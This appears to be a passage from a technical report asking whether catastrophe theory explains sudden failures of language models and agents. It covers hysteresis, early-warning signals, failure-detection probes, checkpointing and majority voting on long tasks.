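A similar test of a single language model would need a size and a stress variable that testers can change separately. In most tests of long tasks, the number of steps has to serve as both. Testers could instead ask a model whether a review is favourable, using the review's length as the size and the share of misspelled words as the stress. A long review contains many independent clues, so the model might behave like a majority vote, with accuracy dropping more sharply as reviews get longer. If the drop sharpened in a regular way, testers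 could use short reviews to predict what share of misspelled words would make the model fail on long ones.

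## Does catastrophe theory describe how AI systems fail?

Catastrophe theory explains how a system under slowly changing conditions can jump from one stable state to another, and why reversing the change may not bring it straight back. Language models can make such jumps when researchers run them in an unusual feedback loop. There is little evidence that they fail this way at ordinary tasks, partly because few researchers have run the right test.

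The French mathematician René Thom developed catastrophe theory in the 1960s, and the British mathematician Christopher Zeeman popularized it in the 1970s. Zeeman's best-known example was a dog that is angry and afraid at the same time. According to *Deep Neural Network in Cusp Catastrophe Model* (Daw and He, 2020), the dog either attacks or flees, and a very small change can decide which. It is least likely to stay neutral.

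### Folds and cusps

Catastrophe theory can be pictured with a ball on hilly ground. The ball's position *x* is the state of the system, *V* is the height of the ground, and the ball settles at the bottom of a valley. The shape of the ground changes as conditions change. If the ball's valley gets shallower and disappears, the ball rolls into another one, perhaps far away. A fold, the simplest catastrophe, occurs when a valley bottom meets a neighbouring hilltop and both vanish.

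The cusp is the next simplest. It has two conditions, *a* and *b*, and the height of the ground is

*V* = *x*⁴/4 − *ax*²/2 − *bx*

The ground is level where the slope of *V* is zero:

*x*³ − *ax* − *b* = 0

If *a* is zero or negative, *x*³ − *ax* always rises with *x*, so there is one valley for every value of *b*. If *a* is positive, *x*³ − *ax* rises, falls and rises again. It turns at *x* = ±√(*a*/3), where its value is ∓(2*a*/3)√(*a*/3). When *b* lies between those two values, the equation has three solutions, which are two valleys and the hilltop between them. Squaring these limits gives 4*a*³ > 27*b*² as the condition for two stable states. Having two stable states under the same conditions is called bistability.

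With *a* = 3, there are two valleys whenever *b* is between −2 and 2. The table shows where the ball rests as *b* slowly falls from 3 to −3 and then rises again.

| *b* | Position as *b* falls | Position as *b* rises |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| 1 | 1.88 | −1.53 |
| 0 | 1.73 | −1.73 |
| −1 | 1.53 | −1.88 |
| −3 | −2.10 | −2.10 |

As *b* falls, the ball stays in the upper valley until *b* reaches −2, then jumps from position 1 to −2. As *b* rises again, the ball stays in the lower valley until *b* reaches +2, then jumps from position −1 to 2. The gap between the two jumps is hysteresis. If *a* were −3, the ball would slide smoothly between the two sides and follow the same path in both directions.

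Random disturbances can shake the ball over the hill before its valley disappears. If the disturbances are strong enough and *b* changes slowly enough, the ball spends most of its time in the deeper valley. With *a* = 3, the valleys are equally deep at *b* = 0, so the ball would switch valleys near that point whether *b* was rising or falling, and the hysteresis would mostly vanish. Random token sampling could have the same effect in a language model.

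### Signs of a cusp

Researchers rarely know the shape of the ground, so they look for four signs of a cusp. Outcomes fall into two clusters with few in between. The state jumps after a small change in conditions. When the change is reversed, the state jumps back at a different point. Two nearly identical starting points can lead to very different outcomes. For example, if *a* rises from −3 to 3, the ball ends up in the upper valley when *b* is slightly above zero and in the lower one when *b* is slightly below.

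Most of these signs have simpler explanations in tests of AI. Pass-or-fail scoring or a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce two clusters of results, and one unlucky token can make two similar runs diverge.

*Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (2026) reports that conversations in which Gemini and GLM models met a false premise fell into two clusters. When the models accepted the premise, they usually did so at once. The paper describes this as a threshold response, but acceptance also varied widely by subject, so the clusters could partly reflect easy and hard cases. In more than 80% of the conversations where a model recovered, it later relapsed, so the recovered state was not very stable.

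### Anxiety and human performance

In the late 1980s, the sports psychologists Lew Hardy and John Fazey used the cusp to explain why some athletes' performance collapses under pressure. In their model, physical arousal, such as a raised heart rate, corresponds roughly to *b*, and worry to *a*. As arousal increases, a calm athlete's performance improves and then declines gently. A worried athlete's performance stays good up to a point and then drops suddenly, and it recovers only after arousal falls well below that point.

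In 1991, Hardy and Gaynor Parfitt tested basketball players' shooting shortly before an important match, when the players were worried, and again afterwards, when they were calmer. In each session, exercise raised the players' heart rates, which then fell again. When the players were worried, their shooting at a given heart rate depended on whether their heart rate was rising or falling. The calmer session was an important control because tiredness could have caused a similar difference in both sessions. Later tests of the catastrophe model gave mixed results.

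The same design would suit language models, with one variable setting the load and another controlling whether performance can jump. A natural choice for the second is how strongly the model's own mistakes affect its next answers, which testers can reduce by removing those mistakes from the context.

### The dispute over catastrophe theory

By the late 1970s, researchers had applied catastrophe theory to embryos, stock markets, prison riots and many other subjects. The mathematicians Hector Sussmann and Raphael Zahler attacked this work in *Nature* in 1977, citing "far-fetched assumptions" and "exaggerated claims", and published a longer critique in 1978.

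Critics of catastrophe theory objected that many models relied on quantities, such as rage and fear, that nobody had a good way to measure. They also argued that the mathematics did not support the conclusions. Thom's classification covers the shapes that can occur close to a critical point, and it allows smooth stretching of the axes. It therefore doesn't give the values at which a jump will happen or guarantee that a cusp describes the system far from that point. Simpler mathematics can also produce jumps.

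Zeeman defended the models as hypotheses that experiments could test. For example, a system that jumps because of a cusp should also show hysteresis. The theory also had clear successes in physics, such as explaining the bright curves of light on the bottom of a swimming pool.

Zeeman's defence is reasonable when researchers can measure the variables and then test a new prediction. Tests of AI have an advantage because error rates and task sizes are easier to measure than a dog's rage. But fitting a cusp to existing data proves little. Daw and He cite a finding that one fitting method cannot distinguish a cusp from a straight-line relationship. In their own simulations, another method often settled on wrong values that fit the data almost as well as the right ones.

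### Folds and cusps in a language model's feedback

The strongest evidence for folds and cusps in language models comes from *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026). Jones measured released models, but not in ordinary use. He kept the prompt fixed and fed back an average of all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities, instead of a single chosen token. Each new average replaced the last one. The model's input could therefore change smoothly, which allowed Jones to calculate folds and cusps from the model itself.

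Jones ran 15 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and studied the smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B, in most detail. Jones varied two controls, temperature and steering, the second of which adds a fixed push to the model's internal state. Depending on the settings, the model settled into a repeating loop of text or wandered chaotically.

At one temperature, the model could get stuck repeating "is it" at steering strengths up to about 6.3% of the typical size of its internal state. At that point, the stable loop met an unstable one and both vanished in what is called a fold. The theory predicts that the model will linger near a loop that has just vanished. Jones calculated how many repetitions the model would linger for at four other folds, and 42 of 48 predictions were correct to within one repetition. Because the predictions were made before the test runs, this is strong evidence that the mathematics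 of folds describes this system.

Jones also found six cusps. Near one, two different six-token loops were stable at the same settings, but only over a range of steering strengths about 0.1% wide. Bistability was much more common elsewhere. In one region, two families of loops were both present at 9,675 of the 49,152 settings tested. For one setting, Jones gave a computer-assisted proof that the "is it" loop and a loop that repeats "The existence" are both stable, so which one the model writes depends on where it starts.

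These loops are not failures at a task, and Jones tested no safety property. In ordinary use, a model adds single tokens to a growing context, and when Jones fed back single sampled tokens instead of the average, the lingering became rare. Jones also looked for a link between the loops' behavior and accuracy on 4,000 multiplication problems. Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 points less accurate on prompts that made its feedback loop chaotic, but the gap disappeared after accounting for problem difficulty.

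Strictly speaking, this work belongs to bifurcation theory, the broader study of how stable behaviour appears and disappears. Thom's classification covers systems that move downhill to a resting point, like the ball. Unlike Jones's loops, these systems cannot cycle, but folds and cusps occur in both.

### A cusp in the load on expert sub-networks

Kiselev (2026) mainly analyses equations in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. If the router keeps choosing the same experts, the others go largely unused.

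Kiselev's model has two experts. Each time the router chooses one, that expert's score rises, and both scores also decay steadily. The difference between the scores, *y*, changes at the rate

d*y*/d*t* = *k* tanh(*y*/2*T*) − *γy* + *h*

- *k* is how strongly each choice reinforces itself.
- *T* is the router's temperature, which makes its choices more even.
- *γ* is how fast the scores decay.
- *h* is any outside preference for the first expert.

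For small *y*, the right-hand side is close to (*k*/2*T* − *γ*)*y* − *ky*³/24*T*³ + *h*. After rescaling, this is the cusp's *ax* − *x*³ + *b*. The router has two stable states if *k* is greater than 2*γT* and *h* is small enough. For example, with *T* = *γ* = 1 and *k* = 4, a router with no outside preference ends up sending about 98% of tokens to one expert. It switches to the other expert only when *h* favours that expert by more than about 1.07.

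Kiselev simulated the router while slowly raising and lowering *h*, and found hysteresis that widened with *k*, as predicted. The simulation mainly checks the algebra, because it follows the rule the equation was derived from. Kiselev also trained small networks with two experts to recognise handwritten digits. A stronger preference for one expert made the load less even and lowered accuracy, and a penalty for uneven load reduced both effects. This is evidence that imbalance can do harm, but not that a cusp causes it. Kiselev notes that when the router must pick a single expert, the other can become almost impossible to bring back into use, for reasons the smooth equation doesn't capture.

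The model also describes a router that keeps adapting, as routers do during training. A deployed AI system's router normally stays fixed, so this mechanism would not explain why the system's accuracy falls on harder tasks.

### A threshold for catastrophic risk

The argument in Perrier's *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) is purely mathematical. In the model, an AI system stays in a safe state while a parameter α is below a critical value and jumps to a harmful state above it. Perrier argues that the chance of an extreme loss is then essentially the chance that α crosses the critical value. If so, keeping α away from that value would limit the risk of disaster.

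The paper's main example does not support this, because it has neither a safe state below the threshold nor a jump at it. The example uses *V* = *x*³ − α*x*, which has no valley when α is negative. When α is positive, it has one at *x* = √(α/3), which starts at zero and moves away gradually as α increases. If the loss is *x*², it grows in proportion to α, so a loss ten times as large requires α to go ten times as far past the threshold. The chance of an extreme loss then depends on how far past the threshold α might go, not just on whether it crosses it.

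Perrier also leaves open what α measures, suggesting computing power, the degree of agency or the strength of attacks, among other things. Sussmann and Zahler criticized earlier models for the same reason. The argument can't be applied to a real AI system until someone identifies such a parameter and shows that the system jumps when that parameter changes.

### A toy model of errors that cause errors

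Self-conditioning, in which a model's errors lead to more errors, could in principle produce two stable states. Suppose a model answers questions in batches, and its error rate in the next batch is

*s* + 0.8*x*²/(*x*² + 0.09)

Here *x* is the error rate in the last batch, and *s* is the error rate when the last batch was perfect. Harder questions raise *s*. The second term is the effect of recent errors. With the invented numbers used here, it adds about 0.8 percentage points when *x* is 3%, 8 points when *x* is 10%, and 40 points when *x* is 30%.

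The table shows where the error rate settles as *s* slowly rises from zero and then falls again.

| *s* | Error rate as *s* rises | Error rate as *s* falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 66% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 68% |
| 2% | 2.6% | 69% |
| 2.9% | 5.5% | 71% |
| 3% | 71% | 71% |

The low error rate disappears in a fold at a value of *s* between 2.9% and 3%. After *s* rises to 3%, the error rate stays below 10% for 26 batches, then passes 50% within the next eight.

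Making the questions easy again does not make the model recover. Even with *s* at zero, its recent errors keep its error rate near 66%. Lowering *s* would trigger a recovery only at about −11%, which is impossible. The model recovers only if something else pushes its error rate below about 13.5%, from where the rate falls to zero by itself.

The strength of the feedback determines whether a collapse can happen, as *a* does in the cusp. If that strength were 0.3 instead of 0.8, raising *s* from 2.9% to 3% would raise the error rate only from 3.2% to 3.4%. Two stable states can exist only if, over some range, one extra percentage point of recent errors adds more than one point to the next error rate. In the toy model, it adds at most 1.7 points.

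Sinha and colleagues' experiments therefore don't establish bistability, though they are good evidence that errors lead to more errors. If each extra percentage point of recent errors raised the next error rate by only half a point, the error rate would settle at twice *s* and never jump. Testers could use the same edited histories to measure the strength of the feedback by plotting the next error rate against the share of wrong answers in the context. If the curve crosses the diagonal, where the two are equal, three times, the model probably has two stable error rates.

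Chance would make different runs collapse at different levels of stress, which would smooth out the jump in their average. For example, when *s* is 2.9%, the boundary between recovery and collapse is a recent error rate of about 6.7%. A model with a true error rate of 5.5% would make at least seven errors in a batch of 100 about 31% of the time, which could be enough to make it collapse.

### What clearing the context does

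In the toy model, a collapse lasts only while the errors remain in the context. A deployed language model's weights normally stay the same during use, so clearing the context returns the model to its starting state. To recover, an agent may also have to discard notes or files that contain the errors.

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) compared ways of undoing the effects of a user's pressure. The user pushed wrong answers on seven open models, using two sets of multiple-choice questions, and then withdrew the pressure. Telling a model that the claim was wrong, instructing it more strongly to ignore the claim, or having it check its answer restored normal behaviour in only 2 or 3 of the 14 combinations of model and question set. Removing the conversation restored it in all 14. Models could also recover with the conversation still in place when given trusted evidence, which raised accuracy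 from 37% to 93%.

Shnaidman calls the lingering effect hysteresis, but the study doesn't show that the models were bistable. The false claim stayed in the context after the user withdrew it, so the model's input had not returned to its original state. Recovery also improved as Shnaidman removed more of the pressure turns, which looks more like a gradually fading influence than a sudden return to normal.

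*Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) reports a similar effect of text in the context. Steering made a model change language, and the model mostly kept using the new language after the steering stopped. Without steering, an opening in that language had the same effect on 11 of 12 prompts. The effect therefore continued because of the text, not because of a lasting change inside the model.

The clearest hysteresis in AI services so far is in overloaded servers, which can stay slow after a surge in demand has ended.

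### How to test for hysteresis

A direct test for hysteresis raises the stress and then lowers it within a single run. Testers could adapt Sinha and colleagues' running sum, in which a model adds numbers to a total turn by turn. They could go from one number per turn up to ten and back down to one, with 50 turns at each level. As in the original experiment, they would score each answer against the model's own previous total. If accuracy at the same level is lower on the way down than on the way up, the run shows hysteresis.

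The stress has to change slowly, or a system with only one stable state can show a gap because it is still catching up. *How Memristors Work* (2026) describes this in electronic components, where the size of the gap depends on how fast the voltage changes. *Non-Markovian Collective Motion from Self-Regulated Perceptual Dynamics* (2025), a study of groups that move together, uses the same kind of sweep and lets the system settle at each level before measuring the gap. Testers should repeat the sweep with more turns at each level. The gap will shrink if it was caused by delay, but it should remain if it was caused by bistability, unless chance tips the model from one state to the other.

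Lost information can also cause a gap between performance before and after stress. Wu and Huang (2026), in *CrystalMem*, cut the storage for an agent's long-term memory to a quarter in stages and then restored it. With four existing memory-management methods, performance returned to only 71–89% of its original level because the agents had deleted or compressed memories to save space and could not get them back. Performance depended on the earlier storage cut, but this doesn't mean that the agents could have two stable states with the same memories.

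In the running sum, the main complication is that the context is longer on the way down. Testers could solve this by showing the model only its last 20 turns. With 50 turns at each level, all errors from the previous level would be out of the context after 20 turns, so any accuracy gap in the last 30 would have to come from errors the model was still making. Testers could also replace the wrong answers in the 20 visible turns with correct ones. If accuracy rose to its earlier level and stayed there, the model's own errors had been keeping it in the worse state.

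## Can a collapse be foreseen, or turned into a gradual decline?

A collapse is hard to foresee from tests in which a system does well, and the proposed warning signs work only for some failures. Researchers have had more success stopping errors from accumulating. In one experiment, a small language model completed more than a million steps without a mistake, although the researchers supplied the method and collected at least three answers for every step.

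### What near-perfect scores leave open

Suppose two models both succeed on 99% of 10-step tasks. The first has a constant error rate, so its success rate after *n* steps is 0.99^(*n*/10). The second's success rate is 0.99^((*n*/10)³), which has a 90-to-10 ratio of about 3, like the steepest curves that Hou and colleagues measured.

| Steps | Constant error rate | Steep curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.5% | 99.9% |
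| 10 | 99% | 99% |
| 20 | 98% | 92% |
| 40 | 96% | 53% |
| 80 | 92% | 0.6% |

The first model reaches a 50% failure rate at about 690 steps and the second at about 41. A hundred runs of five steps would most likely produce no failures from either model. But in 20 runs of 40 steps, the first would fail about once and the second nine or ten times. A few runs at high stress are therefore more informative than many at low stress. Even runs of 40 steps would miss a threshold at 50, so tests need to cover at least as many steps as the system will run in use.

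### Slower recovery as a warning

In catastrophe theory, a system's state can be pictured as a ball in a valley. The valley flattens as the system nears a fold, so the ball rolls back more slowly after each nudge, an effect called critical slowing down. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) proposed using this effect to anticipate sudden shifts in ecosystems, the climate and the brain.

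Let *y* be the system's distance from its resting point, and *a* the share of that distance that remains one time step later. If random nudges have variance *σ*², each step turns the variance *V* of *y* into *a*²*V* + *σ*², which settles at

*V* = *σ*²/(1 − *a*²)

Near a fold, *a* approaches 1. Disturbances then last longer, successive measurements become more alike, and the variance grows. In a simulated population under increasing harvest, the standard deviation rose from 0.016 far from the threshold to 0.091 close to it.

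The toy model of errors that cause more errors behaves this way. When *s*, the error rate after a perfect batch, is 1%, about 20% of a small burst of extra errors carries over to the next batch. The share rises to 46% when *s* is 2%. It reaches 92% when *s* is 2.9%, just before the fold, so a burst takes about eight batches to halve. Testers could look for slow recovery in a real model by inserting a few wrong answers into its history and counting how many turns its accuracy takes to recover. Rising variance would be harder to interpret, because the number of errors in a batch varies more by chance as the average error rate rises, with or without a fold.

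These signs can fail in several ways. A large shock can push the ball over the hill while its valley is still deep, and conditions can change too fast for any signal to appear. Titus and Gelbaum (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, describe valleys that get narrower and steeper before a shift, so that variance falls instead of rising. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found simple ecological models that collapse without showing the usual signals. Scheffer and colleagues note that the same signals can also precede a smooth change, so false alarms occur too.

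Results from real systems are mixed. Scheffer and colleagues cite a rise in the variance of brain activity minutes before an epileptic seizure, but a later study is titled *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (2019). Another is titled *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*. In their review of the field, *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (2026), Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend treating the signals as evidence about a system's resilience, not as predictions of imminent collapse.

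Researchers have barely tried these methods on AI. Jones could calculate how strongly a language model's feedback loop returns to a repeating text, which is the same quantity as recovery speed, but that loop is a different system from ordinary text generation. *World Model Science* (2026) reports 22 experiments on agents doing long tasks. Under more stress, errors in the agents' picture of the world lasted longer and spread further, which resembles slower recovery. But the study found no sharp critical point, and the stress that arose naturally in the tasks was a limited predictor of failure.

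*Entropy Collapse* (2025) argues that there will be no warnings of this kind when models train repeatedly on their own output, because they lose variety through a first-order transition, which is abrupt. But abruptness alone doesn't rule out such warnings. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes point out that a system can slow down as it approaches a fold, even though the jump itself is abrupt.

### Alarms during a run

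A monitor can also check for problems while a model is writing. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* on repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. For each of 3,630 prompts, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters wrote ten responses each, and the researchers marked where each loop began. They then trained probes, which are simple formulas applied to a model's internal state, and set each probe's alarm to go off in at most 5% of healthy responses.

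The table covers loops that set off an alarm and gives the share in which the first alarm came before the loop.

| Model | Probe | Model's uncertainty | Random alarms | Probe's median timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 66% | 11% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 12% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 8% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

The probes gave useful warnings in two of the three models. An alarm based on the model's uncertainty about its next token did worse than chance, because that uncertainty falls only once the model is already repeating itself. On prompts from unfamiliar sources, the probes' early-warning rate fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral.

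The usual way of scoring monitors hides these differences because it measures only whether a monitor separates looping responses from healthy ones. Even a rule that fires when a response hits the length limit scores almost perfectly. False alarms are another problem. Loops are rare, so the 5% limit on false alarms implies roughly 200 of them in the Apertus test, compared with 76 loops caught in time.

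In agents, the warning may come very shortly before the failure. In tests by Song and Cai, only two steps separated a failed record from the first invalid action. But even a late warning can save money. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) examined failed runs that had triggered a warning, such as a sign that the agents were stuck in a loop. At three levels of difficulty, these runs used an average of 55%, 64% and 47% of their tokens after the first warning.

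Correcting an agent is riskier than stopping it. Suppose a run would otherwise fail with probability *p*. A correction rescues a failing run with probability *r* and spoils a good one with probability *d*. The correction changes the chance of success by *pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*, which is positive only if

*p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*)

*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) derives this condition. Suppose correction rescues 20% of failing runs (*r*) and breaks 10% of successful ones (*d*). Correcting every run then raises the success rate by 5 percentage points for an agent that fails half the time, but lowers it by 7 for an agent that fails a tenth of the time. In the study's experiments, gains reached only about one to three points even under favourable conditions.

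### Do confidence and meaning go first?

A model's stated confidence would be a useful warning of collapse if it fell before accuracy did. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, asked ten open models how likely they were to answer factual multiple-choice questions correctly. The models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). After the models were trained to predict their own accuracy, the correlation was 0.73 on new topics.

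But on questions unlike those in training, the models' confidence mostly reflected how consistently they would give the same answer. On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model was far too confident on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. Such confidence could warn of a collapse if stress first makes a model's answers less consistent, but it would miss a switch from one steady answer to another. Yax and colleagues did not raise the difficulty in stages, so their results don't show whether confidence falls before accuracy does.

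*CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, June 2026) compared the order in which two losses occurred. The study removed more and more words from questions, starting with small ones such as "the" and "of", until at most 15 nouns and numbers remained. GPT-4o's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 90% to 74%, then to 22%, 6% and 0.4%. In a second condition, the models saw the full question but had to answer in the shortened style.

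For each of 80 combinations of a model, a question set and a condition, researchers recorded when accuracy had fallen by at least 5 points and when agreement in meaning between the model's answers and its normal answers had fallen by at least 15 points. Both drops occurred in 60 combinations, and in all 60 the drop in agreement came before the drop in accuracy or at the same time.

This is weak evidence of an early warning. The paper lists individual thresholds for three of the eight models, giving 30 cases. In all of them, agreement had already fallen at the first level of compression, so accuracy could not have fallen earlier. Both measures fell in 24 cases, and they fell at the same level in 13 of those. In the remaining six of the 30, accuracy never fell by 5 points, so a fall in agreement would have been a false alarm.

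The measure also reacts to changes in wording. Adeyemi and colleagues describe the result as a divergence in surface text rather than a loss of meaning. Another measure of similarity reversed the order in 36 of the 60 cases.

### Checking steps and saving progress

An operator who can't foresee a failure may still limit the damage by checking the work as it proceeds. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of a fatal error. An agent completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time, and an operator who tests only at the end and restarts after each failed run needs an average of 273 steps to get a good one. If the operator instead saves the agent's state every ten steps, tests each block, and repeats the blocks that fail, the same task takes an average of about 111 steps. For a task of 1,000 steps, the averages are about 23 million steps when testing only at the end and 1,106 when testing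 every ten steps.

These figures assume a perfect test. If the test misses one faulty block in ten, the success rate is about 90% at 100 steps and 35% at 1,000. Success still falls exponentially with the number of steps, but checking lets the system run about ten times as many steps before success drops to the same level. The operator also has to pay for the tests and storage, and restoring a saved state cannot undo an email or a payment that has already been sent.

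Repeating a block helps only if the agent sometimes gets it right. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) distinguishes between tasks that an agent completes on some runs and tasks that it always fails. A restart can help with the first kind, but consistent failure suggests that the agent lacks the ability. In the software experiment by Shen and colleagues, the agent's results varied on only 45 of the 150 tasks.

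A model can also do some of its own checking by reasoning before it answers. In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, such reasoning removed the effect of earlier mistakes.

### A million steps by vote

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used repeated answers instead of a separate test. The task was the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each move went to a fresh call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode. The prompt contained a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position.

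For each move, the system collected answers until one of them was *k* votes ahead of every other. Suppose each vote is right with probability *p* and all wrong votes agree, which is the worst case. Any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins has *k* more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping right and wrong gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, and the original is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as the swapped one. The chance that the right answer wins is therefore

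1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

The chance of completing *n* steps is this number to the power *n*. The table applies the formula to the 20-disk puzzle.

| Accuracy per vote | No voting | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0% | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 0% | 0% | 34% | 98.9% |
| 98% | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 83% |

Meyerson and colleagues set *k* to 3 after estimating the model's accuracy on a sample of moves. The system then solved the whole puzzle without an error.

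Voting requires few model calls for the reliability it adds. Each step needs about *k*/(2*p* − 1) votes on average, or just over three when *k* is 3 and accuracy is 99%. At that accuracy, raising *k* by one allows a task about 99 times as long at the same success rate. But three votes per step still required more than three million calls to solve a puzzle that a short program can solve. Meyerson and colleagues accept that number of calls because they wanted to test whether models can carry out instructions reliably at this scale.

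Dividing the task into single steps is essential, because two answers would rarely match exactly if each call had to produce many moves. At 99% accuracy per move, voting on blocks of 100 moves would cost about 2.7 times as much as voting on single moves, and voting on blocks of 1,000 would cost about 23,000 times as much.

Short calls also kept the error rate per move nearly constant as the number of disks grew, whereas models that write out the whole solution make more errors per move as it gets longer. A short context was safe here because the position and the last move contained everything the model needed. The shortened histories that harmed Mittal's agents may have left out information the agents needed.

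Voting does not make a sudden collapse gradual. With a fixed *k*, the chance of success still decays exponentially with the number of steps, though the drop comes much later. Success also becomes more sensitive to the model's accuracy. In the table, with *k* at 3, a fall in accuracy from 99.9% to 98% per vote takes the system from near-certain success to near-certain failure.

### When errors are shared

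The arithmetic assumes that votes on the same step are independent. If a model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one at some step, more votes only make that wrong answer more likely to win. If this happened at one step in 100,000, the 20-disk puzzle would contain about ten such steps, and the system would almost certainly fail whatever the value of *k*. Yax and colleagues' finding that models can be consistently wrong suggests that this is also a danger outside simple puzzles.

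Meyerson and colleagues saw a mild form of the problem. In a preliminary test, they ran 10,000 moves twice, and no move went wrong both times. But in the full puzzle, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. A sample of 10,000 moves is too small to reveal problems that affect one move in 100,000.

To reduce shared errors, the system discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, and asked again. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding them reduced the number of moves on which both early votes were wrong. Meyerson and colleagues also suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models, but different models can still share mistakes learned from similar training data.

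The method also depends on knowing the steps in advance. Someone fixing a bug doesn't start with a list of steps, and counting identical answers would not work because two good repairs may look quite different. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results from a version in which models divide up large multiplication problems themselves. It is not yet known whether models can reliably divide up less structured work.

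### Handing over the work

An operator can also limit a collapse by keeping the system away from the conditions that cause it. On the steep curve at the start of this section, an agent succeeds 92% of the time at 20 steps and almost never at 80. If the operator sends every task longer than 20 steps to a person who succeeds 95% of the time, the success rate never falls below 92%. This takes up the person's time and slows the service. A surge of long tasks could also overload the staff, and delays would then grow as they do on a busy server.

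A simpler program can take over if a modest result is acceptable. For example, when a vending agent's records contradict each other, a fixed rule could repeat last week's stock order. The business would probably earn less than with an agent at its best, but it would keep selling.

Either kind of handover needs a trigger that the operator can observe, such as the length of the task, repeated tool errors or prolonged voting. Most moves in the million-step puzzle needed only three valid votes, so an operator could send the few that remained undecided after many rounds to a person. This would catch moves on which the model's answers vary, but not those on which it repeatedly gives the same wrong answer.
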